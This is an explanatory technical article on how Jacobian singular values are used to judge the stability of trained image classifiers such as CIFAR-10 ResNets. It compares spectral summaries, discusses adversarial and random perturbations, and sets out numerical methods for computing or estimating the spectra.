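# Jacobian singular values as a measure of stability in trained image classifiers

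## What does a layer's Jacobian say about a small change in the image?

The Jacobian singular values of a neural network layer are the factors by which that layer stretches or shrinks small changes to its input. Researchers use them to judge the stability of trained image classifiers, meaning whether a slight change to an image fades as it passes through the network or grows until the network gives a different answer. The approach comes from the study of nonlinear systems, where a common first step is to approximate the system near one operating point with a matrix.

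*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Some such alterations are too faint for a person to notice, so the size of a change to the input is a poor guide to its effect on the output. That effect depends on how each part of the network transforms the change.

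### A classifier as a chain of layers

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture, as a list of numbers, and returns one score for each class it knows. The class with the highest score is its answer. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input has 3,072 numbers and the output has ten. In between, the network works through a chain of layers, each of which takes the numbers that the previous one produced:

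scores = f_K( … f₂( f₁(image) ) … )

Most of these layers are convolutions. A convolution slides small filters, often 3 × 3 positions, across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. This gives one grid of numbers per filter, and the stack of grids is called an activation map. Batch normalisation usually follows, and after training it only rescales and shifts each grid by fixed amounts. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without the ReLUs, the whole chain would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix and adding a constant.

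Longer chains ought to do at least as well as shorter ones, but He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one on CIFAR-10, even on its own training images. Their remedy was the residual network, or ResNet. Its building block, the residual unit, computes a correction R(x) to its input x, adds the input back, and applies a ReLU to the sum:

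output = ReLU( x + R(x) )

The skip connection carries x around the layers that compute the correction R, and those layers form the residual branch. If a unit should ideally leave x unchanged, training only has to push R towards zero.

The CIFAR-10 versions of these networks group their units into three stages, each working on activation maps of one size. The maps have 16 grids of 32 × 32 (16,384 numbers) in the first stage, 32 grids of 16 × 16 (8,192) in the second and 64 grids of 8 × 8 (4,096) in the third. The first unit of the second and third stages resizes the maps. ResNet-110 has 18 units per stage with two convolutions in each, plus one layer at each end of the network, for a total of 110 layers. ResNet-56 has nine units per stage.

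### Linearisation and the Jacobian

Take any piece of such a network, whether a layer, a unit, a stage or the whole thing, and call it F. Feed it an input y, then feed it y plus a small change d. The output changes by

F(y + d) − F(y) = J d + remainder

Here J is the Jacobian of F at y, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th output number with respect to the j-th input number. For a smooth function, the remainder shrinks with the square of the length of d, so a change ten times smaller leaves an error about a hundred times smaller. Dropping the remainder is called linearisation. In a ReLU network, the remainder is exactly zero for changes small enough that no ReLU switches on or off, because every operation is then linear apart from constant shifts. The derivative does not exist at the switching point.

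A Jacobian belongs to one input. Another image switches on other ReLUs and so gives another matrix. The dependence is easy to see in a residual unit. The derivative of a ReLU is one where its input is positive and zero where it is negative, so the ReLU enters the Jacobian as a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros, and the unit's Jacobian is

J = D ( I + B )

The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection, and B is the Jacobian of the residual branch. The skip connection passes a small change on as it is, the branch adds B times that change, and the final ReLU then zeroes the entries where it is off.

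These matrices vary widely in size. A residual unit in the first stage of a CIFAR-10 ResNet has a 16,384 × 16,384 Jacobian, with about 268 million entries. The Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the image has only 10 rows and 3,072 columns. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) call it the input-output Jacobian in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*.

### Singular values and gain

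The singular value decomposition puts the Jacobian's 268 million derivatives in a usable form. It factors any matrix as J = U S Vᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V, called the right singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. The columns u₁, u₂, … of U, called the left singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The diagonal of S holds the nonnegative singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which together form the spectrum. The matrix maps each vᵢ to sᵢuᵢ, so it maps a small sphere of input changes onto an ellipsoid whose half-axes are proportional to the singular values.

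A general change d lies along no single singular vector, but it is always a sum of them:

d = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where aᵢ is the dot product of d with vᵢ, the amount of d that points that way. Multiplying by J gives

J d = a₁s₁u₁ + a₂s₂u₂ + …

Because the u's are perpendicular and have length one, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length of the output change:

‖J d‖² = a₁²s₁² + a₂²s₂² + …

The squared length of the input change is a₁² + a₂² + …, by the same argument. The gain is the length of the output change divided by the length of the input change. Its square is therefore a weighted average of the squared singular values, where each weight is the share of the input change's squared length that lies along the corresponding right singular vector. The gain is at most s₁, and it equals s₁ only when the input change is a combination of right singular vectors with singular value s₁.

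For example, the matrix J with rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.4, −0.3) has singular values 2 and 0.5, with right singular vectors v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6).

- Along v₁, the output is (1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8, 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8) = (2, 0). The change has doubled.
- Along v₂, the output is (0, 0.5). The change has halved.
- In between, take d = (1, 0). It has a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.8, so the formula gives 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 1.6 for the squared length. Direct multiplication gives (1.2, 0.4), whose squared length is 1.44 + 0.16, also 1.6. The gain is about 1.26.

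In the last case, the change (1, 0) points more towards the shrinking direction than the stretching one, but it still grows because the formula squares the singular values. The stretching direction accounts for 36 per cent of the squared length before the matrix is applied and 90 per cent afterwards. With this matrix, a change keeps its length when one fifth of its squared length lies along v₁, and grows when more does.

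A matrix with more columns than rows maps some input directions to zero. The input-output Jacobian of a CIFAR-10 classifier has at most ten nonzero singular values, so there are at least 3,062 perpendicular directions in which a small change to the image leaves every class score unchanged, to first order. Likewise, the first unit of the second stage has 16,384 inputs and 8,192 outputs, so its Jacobian maps at least 8,192 perpendicular input directions to zero.

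### Random and adversarial perturbations

The gain depends on the singular values, which the network and the image determine, and on the components aᵢ, which depend on the change. The literature compares two ways of choosing the change.

A random perturbation is noise with no preferred direction. If each pixel's noise is drawn independently from the same zero-centred distribution, aᵢ² has the same expected value for every singular vector. The expected squared length of the output change is then the expected squared length of the input change times the average of the squared singular values, including the zeros for surplus directions. For the 2 × 2 matrix, this average is 2.125. The rule holds only for the first layer the noise reaches, because the change in that layer's output has preferred directions.

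An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues brought these perturbations to wide notice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a numerical optimiser to search for the change of smallest Euclidean length that would move an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a small network for handwritten digits misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, left its error at 0 per cent.

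Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to small changes in the image. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, the weights have average magnitude m, and each value can change by at most ε. Changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes all the contributions add up, which raises the score by εmn. If the directions are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and when the weights have similar magnitudes the score typically changes by only about εm√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the first effect is √3,072, or about 55, times as large as the second.

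The same reasoning gives a quick attack on a deep network, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

perturbation = ε × sign( gradient of the loss with respect to the image )

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Computing the perturbation takes one backward pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, an ε of 0.1 gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15 per cent. This perturbation can differ from the top right singular vector of the input-output Jacobian, because FGSM raises the loss under a cap on each pixel, while the singular vector gives the largest change in the scores for a given Euclidean length, whether or not that change alters the predicted class. How closely the two directions agree in a particular network has to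 be measured.

### Several layers at once

A change that leaves one layer enters the next. The rule for following it is the chain rule, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes as the cornerstone of any derivative computation: the Jacobian of a composition is the product of the Jacobians. For n layers,

J = Jₙ … J₂ J₁

with the first layer on the right, and with each factor taken at the activation map that the image itself produces at that point in the chain. A stage's Jacobian is the product of its units' Jacobians, and the input-output Jacobian is the product of everything.

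Without their final ReLUs, two residual units in a row have the Jacobian (I + B₂)(I + B₁) = I + B₁ + B₂ + B₂B₁, where B₁ and B₂ are the Jacobians of their branches. The change at the output is therefore the original change plus what the branches add. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) made the corresponding point about the gradients that flow backwards in training, and noted that it is only approximate when a ReLU follows each addition, as in the original design.

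When we use the chain rule to combine layers, we have to track the direction of the change, because each layer's gain depends on it. For example, applying the 2 × 2 matrix above to the change (1, 0) multiplies its length by 1.26. Applying the same matrix again multiplies the new length by about 1.67, because the first pass turned the change towards v₁.

### Where the diagnostic comes from

Interest in the Jacobian of a trained network predates adversarial examples. In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) trained autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an input and rebuild it, with a penalty equal to the sum of the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian. This is also the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values. They added the penalty because they hypothesized that a good representation should change very little when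 its input changes slightly.

Szegedy and colleagues proposed measuring a classifier's instability layer by layer in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. They reasoned that if tiny input changes produce large output changes, some layers must be amplifying them, and that each layer's spectrum would show by how much. They worked with the Lipschitz constant, the largest gain a layer can have between any two inputs. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of a layer with a ReLU is at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the product of these values across layers bounds the gain of the whole network. This bound is conservative. It uses only the weights, so it is the same for every image, whereas the layer's Jacobian at a given image is the weight matrix with the rows of the inactive ReLUs set to zero, and its largest singular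 value is equal or smaller. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not prove that any exist.

In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) examined Jacobians at actual images instead of weights. They linearised ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 networks trained on CIFAR-10, mainly one residual unit at a time, and judged stability from the singular values, using the number above one as a coarse measure. Most earlier work on network Jacobians was about what makes a network easy to train, and it often treated simplified networks in the limit of great depth or width.

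The experiments examined how perturbations of the input image grow or shrink as they travel through the network, how much this depends on the image, and whether adversarial perturbations differ from random ones in a way that linearisation can help analyse. The last comparison used adversarial perturbations generated with FGSM and random noise drawn from a uniform distribution. The noise was scaled to the same magnitude as the attack, so any difference in growth had to come from direction, not size.

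## What counts as unstable?

Rothauge and colleagues call a direction unstable if its singular value is above one, because the layer amplifies changes along that right singular vector. If the value is below one, the direction is stable. A residual unit in the first stage has 16,384 right singular vectors, which they summarize coarsely by counting the singular values above one.

In their count, they used a cutoff of 1.01 and treated singular values from 0.99 to 1.01 as equal to one, presumably because a computed value almost never equals one exactly. This band makes little difference in a single unit, but a gain of 1.01 in each of the 54 units of ResNet-110 would lengthen a change by 71 per cent.

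### Why the threshold is one

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so their gains multiply. A change that grew by 5 per cent in each of 54 units would end up about 14 times as long, and one that shrank by 5 per cent in each would keep about 6 per cent of its length. Only a gain of one preserves the length at any depth. In a residual network, a unit passes its input through unchanged if its branch adds no correction and every final ReLU is on. Its Jacobian is then the identity matrix, and all its singular values are one.

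If no layer has a singular value above one, no small change can grow as it passes through the network. But a network can shrink every small change even if some of its layers have singular values above one. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate of a change by 2 and the second by 0.4, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.4 and the second by 2. Each layer has an unstable direction, but together they multiply every change by 0.8.

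Research on initialization had already aimed for singular values near one. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transposes of the same Jacobians, which have the same singular values, so gradients can also explode or vanish. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) describe two conditions on the input-output Jacobian. The weaker condition keeps the mean squared singular value of order one at any depth. The stronger, dynamical isometry, requires all the singular values to be close to one. They found that ReLU networks cannot achieve this, but Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2018) showed in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* that residual networks can, whatever their activation function.

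Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025) use "stable" more loosely in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*. They call a network stable if the largest singular value of its input-output Jacobian, averaged over random draws of the weights, neither grows nor vanishes exponentially with depth. A fully connected ReLU network with layers of width n meets this condition if its weights start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance 2/n. Its largest singular value still grows with depth, but more slowly, and they consider this growth harmless at the usual depths of 10 to 100 layers. A network can therefore be stable by their definition and still have many unstable directions by the rule of Rothauge and colleagues. The definition of Dadoun and colleagues also describes a way of choosing starting weights, whereas the count of unstable directions describes a trained network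 at one image.

### Two spectra and four summaries

There are three obvious alternatives to the count. The largest singular value gives the worst-case gain. The root-mean-square singular value, which Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017) call the quadratic mean norm in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, summarises the gain for random noise. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures growth per layer on a logarithmic scale, so its threshold is zero, the logarithm of one.

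Spectra A and B are invented examples with 1,000 singular values each. A has one value of 30 and 999 values of 0.9, while B has 500 values of 1.05 and 500 of 0.95.

| Summary | Spectrum A | Spectrum B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values above one | 1 | 500 |
| Largest value | 30 | 1.05 |
| Root-mean-square value | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Natural logarithm of the largest value | 3.40 | 0.05 |

A is worse than B on every line of the table except the count, by which B is 500 times worse, and it is hard to think of an application in which one would prefer A. A change chosen by an attacker can grow thirtyfold in A but by at most 5 per cent in B. Attacking A also takes less precision, because a change grows once 0.02 per cent of its squared length lies along the strong direction, while in B about 49 per cent has to lie along the unstable directions.

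Random noise also grows more in A, but the figure of 1.31 is a root-mean-square gain, which describes the average of many draws better than a typical one. On average, a thousandth of a noise vector's squared length lies along the strong direction, and that thousandth accounts for more than half of the output's squared length. The share along the strong direction varies greatly from draw to draw, and about half of all draws grow by less than a factor of 1.10.

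The count equals the largest dimension of a subspace of input changes in which every nonzero change grows. That dimension is 500 in B and one in A. The count doesn't depend on how much the changes grow, so a singular value of 1.02 adds as much to it as a value of 30.

For a single layer, the Lyapunov exponent is just the logarithm of the largest singular value, so it becomes useful only over many layers. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) adapted it from the theory of chaotic systems, replacing time with the layer number. They take the Jacobian from the input to layer ℓ, find its largest singular value, and divide the logarithm of that value by ℓ. If a change passes through one unit with a gain of 30 and then 53 units with a gain of 0.9, it ends at about 11 per cent of its original length, and its average logarithmic growth is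 −0.04 per unit. If it passes through 54 units with a gain of 1.05, it ends 14 times as long, with an average growth of +0.05. Judging by the largest gain in any one unit would wrongly make the first case look less stable than the second.

The exponent has to be computed from the Jacobian of the whole chain. Averaging the logarithms of each layer's largest singular value gives an upper bound, which is exact only if each layer turns the change into the next layer's most sensitive direction. For the pair of layers above, which together multiply every change by 0.8, that average is log 2, but the true exponent is negative.

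### The count depends on the units

All of these summaries except the exponent of a very deep chain share the weakness that an activation map has no natural units. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) treats this symmetry as well known and traces it to work from 2015 onwards.

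What the symmetry does to the spectrum of a residual unit takes a short derivation. (It is a calculation, and not a measurement on a trained network.) Pick a positive factor for each channel, that is, for each grid of numbers in the activation map, and let S be the diagonal matrix that multiplies every number by its channel's factor. The aim is to replace every activation map x in the stage by Sx. To do so, replace each branch R by a branch R′ with

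R′(y) = S R( S⁻¹ y )

In the weights, this means dividing the entries of the branch's first convolution that read a given channel by that channel's factor, and multiplying the scale and shift of the branch's last batch normalisation by the factor of the channel they write to. The unit then gives

ReLU( Sx + R′(Sx) ) = ReLU( S( x + R(x) ) ) = S ReLU( x + R(x) )

which is the old output multiplied by S. The layers that feed the stage apply S to their output, the layer that reads the stage's result divides it out again, and every image gets the same class scores as before. The same ReLUs are on, so the diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros does not change. The Jacobian of the branch becomes S B S⁻¹, and since diagonal matrices commute, the Jacobian of the unit becomes

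J′ = D ( I + S B S⁻¹ ) = S D ( I + B ) S⁻¹ = S J S⁻¹

Rescaling the channels turns J into a matrix J′ with the same eigenvalues but, in general, different singular values. For example, let J have rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.9), with singular values 0.951 and 0.851. Multiplying the first channel by 10 and leaving the second unchanged gives J′ rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9), with singular values 1.530 and 0.530. The number of singular values above 1 rises from 0 to 1, although the classifier still gives each image the same answer as before.

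The derivation has conditions:

- The activation function must be a ReLU or share its scaling property, which smooth functions such as the GELU lack.
- Batch normalisation must be in its evaluation mode, with its scales and shifts fixed.
- The stage must not contain layer normalisation, which divides all the channels by a size computed from them jointly, so that a change of units in one channel would leak into the others.

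*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves the symmetry under stricter conditions, for ReLU networks with no normalisation layers and with an independent weight on each connection. A convolution reuses its weights at every position, so one factor has to apply to a whole grid. Because the skip connection carries x forward unchanged, all the units of a stage must also share the same S. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (2019) uses separate factors for each block, so it considers only ResNets in which every shortcut is a learned 1 × 1 convolution that can absorb them.

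Changing the units of the channels changes how length is measured. Do and Thai (2026) make this measure explicit in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*. They define the length of a change v as the square root of vᵀMv, where M is a chosen symmetric positive-definite matrix, so v grows if vᵀ(JᵀMJ − M)v is positive. With M = I, this is Euclidean length, and the threshold for growth is a singular value of one. Rescaling the channels by S and using Euclidean length is equivalent to keeping the original channels and setting M = S². The classifier's answers give no reason to prefer one S over another.

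Eigenvalues do not have this problem, and they are defined for any unit that keeps the size of its activation map. Rothauge and colleagues mention them but use only singular values. In the 2 × 2 example, both eigenvalues are 0.9 under either scaling. If the matrix were applied repeatedly, every change would eventually die out, but in the rescaled version a change along the second channel would first grow to 3.9 times its original length, after about ten steps. Eigenvalues do not reflect this temporary growth. They also describe repeated application of a single matrix, whereas the units of a trained network all have different Jacobians.

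Rescaling affects the Lyapunov exponent less. If the factors in S lie between 1 and 10, rescaling can change the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the image to a given layer by at most a factor of 10, which shifts the exponent by at most log 10 divided by the number of layers. This shift tends to zero as depth increases, but the problem remains at the depth of real classifiers. With 54 units the shift can still reach 0.043, almost as much as steady growth of 5 per cent per unit would add.

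The singular values of the input-output Jacobian depend on the units of the pixels and class scores, but not on those of the hidden layers, which cancel. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) makes the point about gradients, whose size changes with how practitioners normalise their data. A network whose top singular value is 30 for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 has a top singular value of 0.12 for the same pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. Multiplying all the class scores by a positive constant multiplies the singular values by the same constant without changing the predicted class.

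### Relative gain

A common remedy is to compare each change with the size of the thing that changes. A change of length 1 matters more in an activation map of length 10 than in one of length 1,000. The relative gain of a layer is

relative gain = ( output change / output size ) ÷ ( input change / input size )

and so it equals the ordinary gain times the input size, divided by the output size. Numerical analysts call the largest relative gain the condition number. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, use it to bound the effect of rounding errors, and give it as the largest singular value times ‖x‖ / ‖F(x)‖ when both sizes are Euclidean.

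Philipp and colleagues developed the average-case version because of the same problem with units. They proved that for any trainable network, there is another with the same depth, predictions and training error whose Jacobians grow exponentially at any chosen rate. The construction multiplies each layer by a constant and corrects for it in training. Their gradient scale coefficient is the Jacobian's root-mean-square singular value multiplied by the ratio of the input's magnitude to the output's. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant changes the Jacobian and the activations together, so the constant cancels.

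The experiments covered seven kinds of fully connected network, each with 50 linear layers of width 100, random starting weights and Gaussian noise as input. The coefficient, measured at the error, grew almost exactly exponentially with depth in four of the seven. Three of those four had normalisation layers, which are supposed to prevent such growth. The paper gives no cut-off and states that there is no objective threshold beyond which the rate of growth becomes harmful.

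Relative gain still depends on channel units, because a rescaling factor cancels when it is the same for the whole layer but not when it differs between channels. If the 2 × 2 unit above receives x = (1, 1) and returns Jx = (1, 0.9), the largest relative gain is 0.951 × 1.414 / 1.345, or 1.00. After the first channel is rescaled by a factor of 10, the unit receives (10, 1) and returns (10, 0.9), and the largest relative gain is 1.53.

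Budzinskiy and colleagues also define a componentwise condition number, which compares the change in each entry with that entry's size. The channel factors do cancel in this number, and in the example it is 1 before and after. It is limited in ReLU networks, where many entries are exactly zero. Any change to a zero entry is infinitely large relative to it, so the componentwise number covers only changes that leave zero entries at zero, and leaves out the effect of switching on an inactive channel.

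### Layers that change dimension

The second stage's first unit has at least 8,192 singular values of zero because of its shape, whatever its weights are. If the other 8,192 were all exactly one, no direction would be unstable, and half of the directions would be mapped to zero. Random noise would keep 71 per cent of its length on average, because the mean of the squared singular values would be one half. For the noise to keep its full length, the nonzero values would have to be √2, about 1.41, and all 8,192 of those directions would count as unstable.

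Whether noise that falls to 71 per cent of its total length has shrunk depends on how it is measured. This unit's output has half as many numbers as its input, so the noise has the same average size per number as before. Someone who measures changes per number would therefore put the threshold for this unit at 0.71 instead of one. Averages of singular values also depend on which values are included. Philipp and colleagues divide the sum of squared singular values by the number of inputs, which includes the zeros forced by the smaller output and gives the right answer for noise. Averaging only the nonzero values would give one.

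Singular values can also be zero inside a stage. When a unit's final ReLU switches off an output, the corresponding row of the Jacobian becomes zero. If half of the outputs are off, at least half of the singular values are zero, so the count can be at most half of the total. A low count can therefore mean either that the unit stretches few of the directions it lets through or only that it lets few through.

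### The entropy of the spectrum

A recent proposal leaves the threshold out. Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, summarises a spectrum by its entropy. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares p₁, p₂, …, and compute

H = −( p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

The entropy is zero if only one singular value is nonzero, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of values, if they are all equal. Katende claims that it measures typical sensitivity, while the largest singular value measures only the worst case.

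The entropy depends only on each singular value's share of their sum, so multiplying every singular value by 100 does not change it, although every gain is then 100 times as large. Katende's theorem bounds the expected squared output change by the squared size of the noise, times the exponential of the entropy, times a constant that is supposed to depend only on the number of outputs. But the proof includes the squared sum of the singular values in that constant, and this sum depends on the network and the image. As stated, the bound fails for any network if one scales up its outputs far enough.

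The direction of the effect is also doubtful. Katende says that concentrated spectra go with smaller typical sensitivity. But the spectra (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum, and the first, which is as concentrated as possible, has the larger mean squared value, 2 against 1. Spectrum A also has lower entropy than spectrum B, 6.83 against 6.91 in natural logarithms, out of a possible 6.91, yet A amplifies random noise more. Another summary in the same paper, the largest singular value divided by the median one, separates A and B far better, at 33 against 1.05, though it also ignores the overall scale.

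Katende compared the entropy with the stability of attributions, the gradients of the predicted class's score that people use to see which pixels mattered. Katende added small noise to each test image and recorded how much the gradient changed. The correlation between entropy and this change was weak on both MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, and on MNIST it varied from one training run to another. Part of the reason may be that the test measures how fast the Jacobian varies near an image, which the spectrum at that image does not determine.

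Comparing whole models gave a similar result. Katende trained CIFAR-10 models with and without a penalty on the spectrum. Their entropies were nearly equal (3.102 and 3.101), but the distance between attributions before and after a perturbation was 51 with the penalty and 220 without it. On CIFAR-100, the entropies were 3.901 and 3.900, and the distances were 14 and 47. Katende credits the improvement mainly to suppressing a few extreme singular directions, which barely changed the entropy.

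## How are the singular values of a real network computed?

Summarizing a spectrum requires its singular values or good estimates of them, and the Jacobians are large. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56, the Jacobian of a first-stage unit has 268 million entries and takes up 1.07 GB in single precision (four bytes per number). The Jacobian of a regular unit takes up a quarter of that in the second stage and a sixteenth in the third. Storing the Jacobians of all 27 units for a single image would take about 13 GB.

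The time needed to compute all the singular values of a stored matrix grows with the cube of its side. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) puts the practical limit of such direct methods on standard hardware at a side of about 100,000. The Jacobians of the CIFAR-10 units are well below this limit, so a full decomposition is slow but possible. Jacobians in networks for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, can exceed it. The first stage of ResNet-18 works on 64 grids of 56 × 56, or 200,704 numbers, so one unit's Jacobian has a side of 200,704 and would fill 161 GB.

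### Multiplying by a matrix without storing it

Most methods for large matrices need only the products Jv and Jᵀu for given vectors v and u, not the individual entries of J. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, gives Jv in forward mode and Jᵀu in reverse mode, which is ordinary backpropagation.

For a residual unit, the Jacobian is J = D(I + B), and the product Jv takes four steps:

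1. Run the image through the network and record which of the unit's ReLUs are on.
2. Apply the branch's first convolution to v and multiply each channel by the scale of the batch normalisation. The shift drops out, because a constant has no derivative.
3. Set the entries to zero where the inner ReLU is off, apply the second convolution and scale again. The result is Bv.
4. Add v, and set the entries to zero where the final ReLU is off.

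Computing Jᵀu applies the same operations in reverse order, with transposed convolutions. Rothauge and colleagues wrote the forward product as a small network module that takes the activation map and the vector as inputs.

With 16 channels and 3 × 3 filters, the two convolutions need about 4.7 million multiplications, compared with about 268 million for multiplying a vector by the stored matrix. The routine can also build the full matrix one column at a time by multiplying each of the 16,384 coordinate vectors. That takes about 77 billion multiplications, far fewer than the decomposition, which needs on the order of 16,384 cubed, or 4.4 trillion.

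### The largest singular value

Power iteration finds the largest singular value s₁ with these two products alone:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length one.
2. Compute y = Jv. The length of y is the current estimate of s₁.
3. Compute Jᵀy and divide it by its length to get the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Each round multiplies the part of v along the i-th right singular vector by sᵢ², so v gradually aligns with the first one. For example, the matrix with rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.4, −0.3) has singular values 2 and 0.5. Starting from v = (1, 0), the first three estimates of the largest singular value are 1.26, 1.994 and 2.000.

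The estimate never exceeds s₁, because no vector of length one has a larger gain. How fast it approaches s₁ depends on the ratio of the second singular value to the first. If the second is half the first, each round cuts the second singular vector's share of v by a factor of four relative to the first's. If the second is 99 per cent of the first, each round cuts that share by only 2 per cent, and a rule that ends the computation when the estimate changes little may end it too early.

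*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) applied the method to a model that repeats the same computation on its internal state. The paper used 10 rounds and a tolerance of 0.001 on the relative change in the estimate, and 98.6 per cent of the results met that criterion. These estimates had settled, but they were not necessarily within 0.1 per cent of the true values.

Power iteration starts from a random vector because any fixed starting vector is perpendicular to the top singular vector of some matrices, and for those matrices the method misses s₁. Epperly and colleagues note that, despite decades of searching, no one has found a deterministic algorithm nearly as fast as power iteration with a random start.

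### The top ten or thirty

Power iteration keeps only the last vector, whereas Lanczos methods also keep the earlier ones and look for the largest gain among all their combinations. Lanczos methods therefore usually need fewer products for the same accuracy, and they also estimate the next few singular values. Rothauge and colleagues used ARPACK, a library of such methods, alongside LAPACK's direct routines.

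A randomised singular value decomposition starts from a block of K random vectors. It multiplies the whole block by J and Jᵀ in turn, and makes the vectors perpendicular again along the way so that they do not all collapse onto the first singular vector. A small decomposition at the end gives the top K singular values and vectors. Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, used a published routine of this type, Algorithm 971, on residual branches with 16,384 inputs. They ran T = 20 iterations for the top K = 10 to 30 values. For a matrix of side D, they give the cost as

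T D² K + T K³   instead of   D³

up to constant factors. With T = 20 and K = 30, the left side is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ and the right side 4.4 × 10¹², a saving of about 27 times. The D² is the price of multiplying one vector by a stored matrix. For their branches, which have two convolutions on 64 grids of 16 × 16, a matrix-free product would take about 19 million multiplications in place of 268 million.

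Li and Papyan studied how the leading singular values and vectors behave, so the top 30 were enough. They are not enough to count the singular values above one, because if all 30 exceed one, we know only that the count is at least 30. Raising K, the number of values computed, until a value falls below one removes most of the saving in computation. For spectrum B, with 500 of its 1,000 values above one, K would have to reach 501.

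### Averages from random vectors

The sum of the squared singular values takes little compute to estimate. If the entries of a vector u are independent standard normal numbers, the expected squared length of Ju equals this sum, so averaging the squared length over a few draws of u gives an estimate. Dividing by the number of input dimensions gives the mean squared gain for random noise. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes this method for classifiers, with one forward-mode product per draw. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) uses a closely related estimator during training, because forming the full matrix at every step would take too much compute.

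The number of draws needed depends on the spectrum. For one draw, the standard deviation relative to the sum is √(2Σsᵢ⁴) / Σsᵢ², which is 4.5 per cent for spectrum B and 74 per cent for spectrum A, with its single value of 30. Averaging about 220 draws would reduce the figure for A to 5 per cent. Power iteration converges almost at once here, so it is better to use it to find the value of 30 and then estimate only the rest.

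### Estimating the count above one

The count is also a sum over the spectrum, in which each singular value contributes one if it is above the threshold and zero if it is below. The jump from zero to one at the threshold causes difficulty.

Di Napoli, Polizzi and Saad (2013), in *Efficient estimation of eigenvalue counts in an interval*, describe an exact method that can count the singular values above a threshold without computing them. Applied to the Jacobian J, it subtracts the squared threshold from the diagonal of JᵀJ and factors the result as L E Lᵀ, where L is triangular and E is diagonal. E has as many positive entries as J has singular values above the threshold. The method still requires storing the matrix and takes cubic time.

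Their alternative, which takes less computation, replaces the jump with a polynomial in JᵀJ. The polynomial needs only products with J and Jᵀ, and random vectors then give the sum as before. They found that the error comes mostly from how poorly the polynomial approximates the jump, and that eigenvalues clustered near the threshold can make this error much larger. A trained residual unit is hard for this method because its spectrum has a large plateau at one. *Estimation of spectral gaps for sparse symmetric matrices* (2024) uses a similar approach and has to assume that no eigenvalue lies exactly on the threshold.

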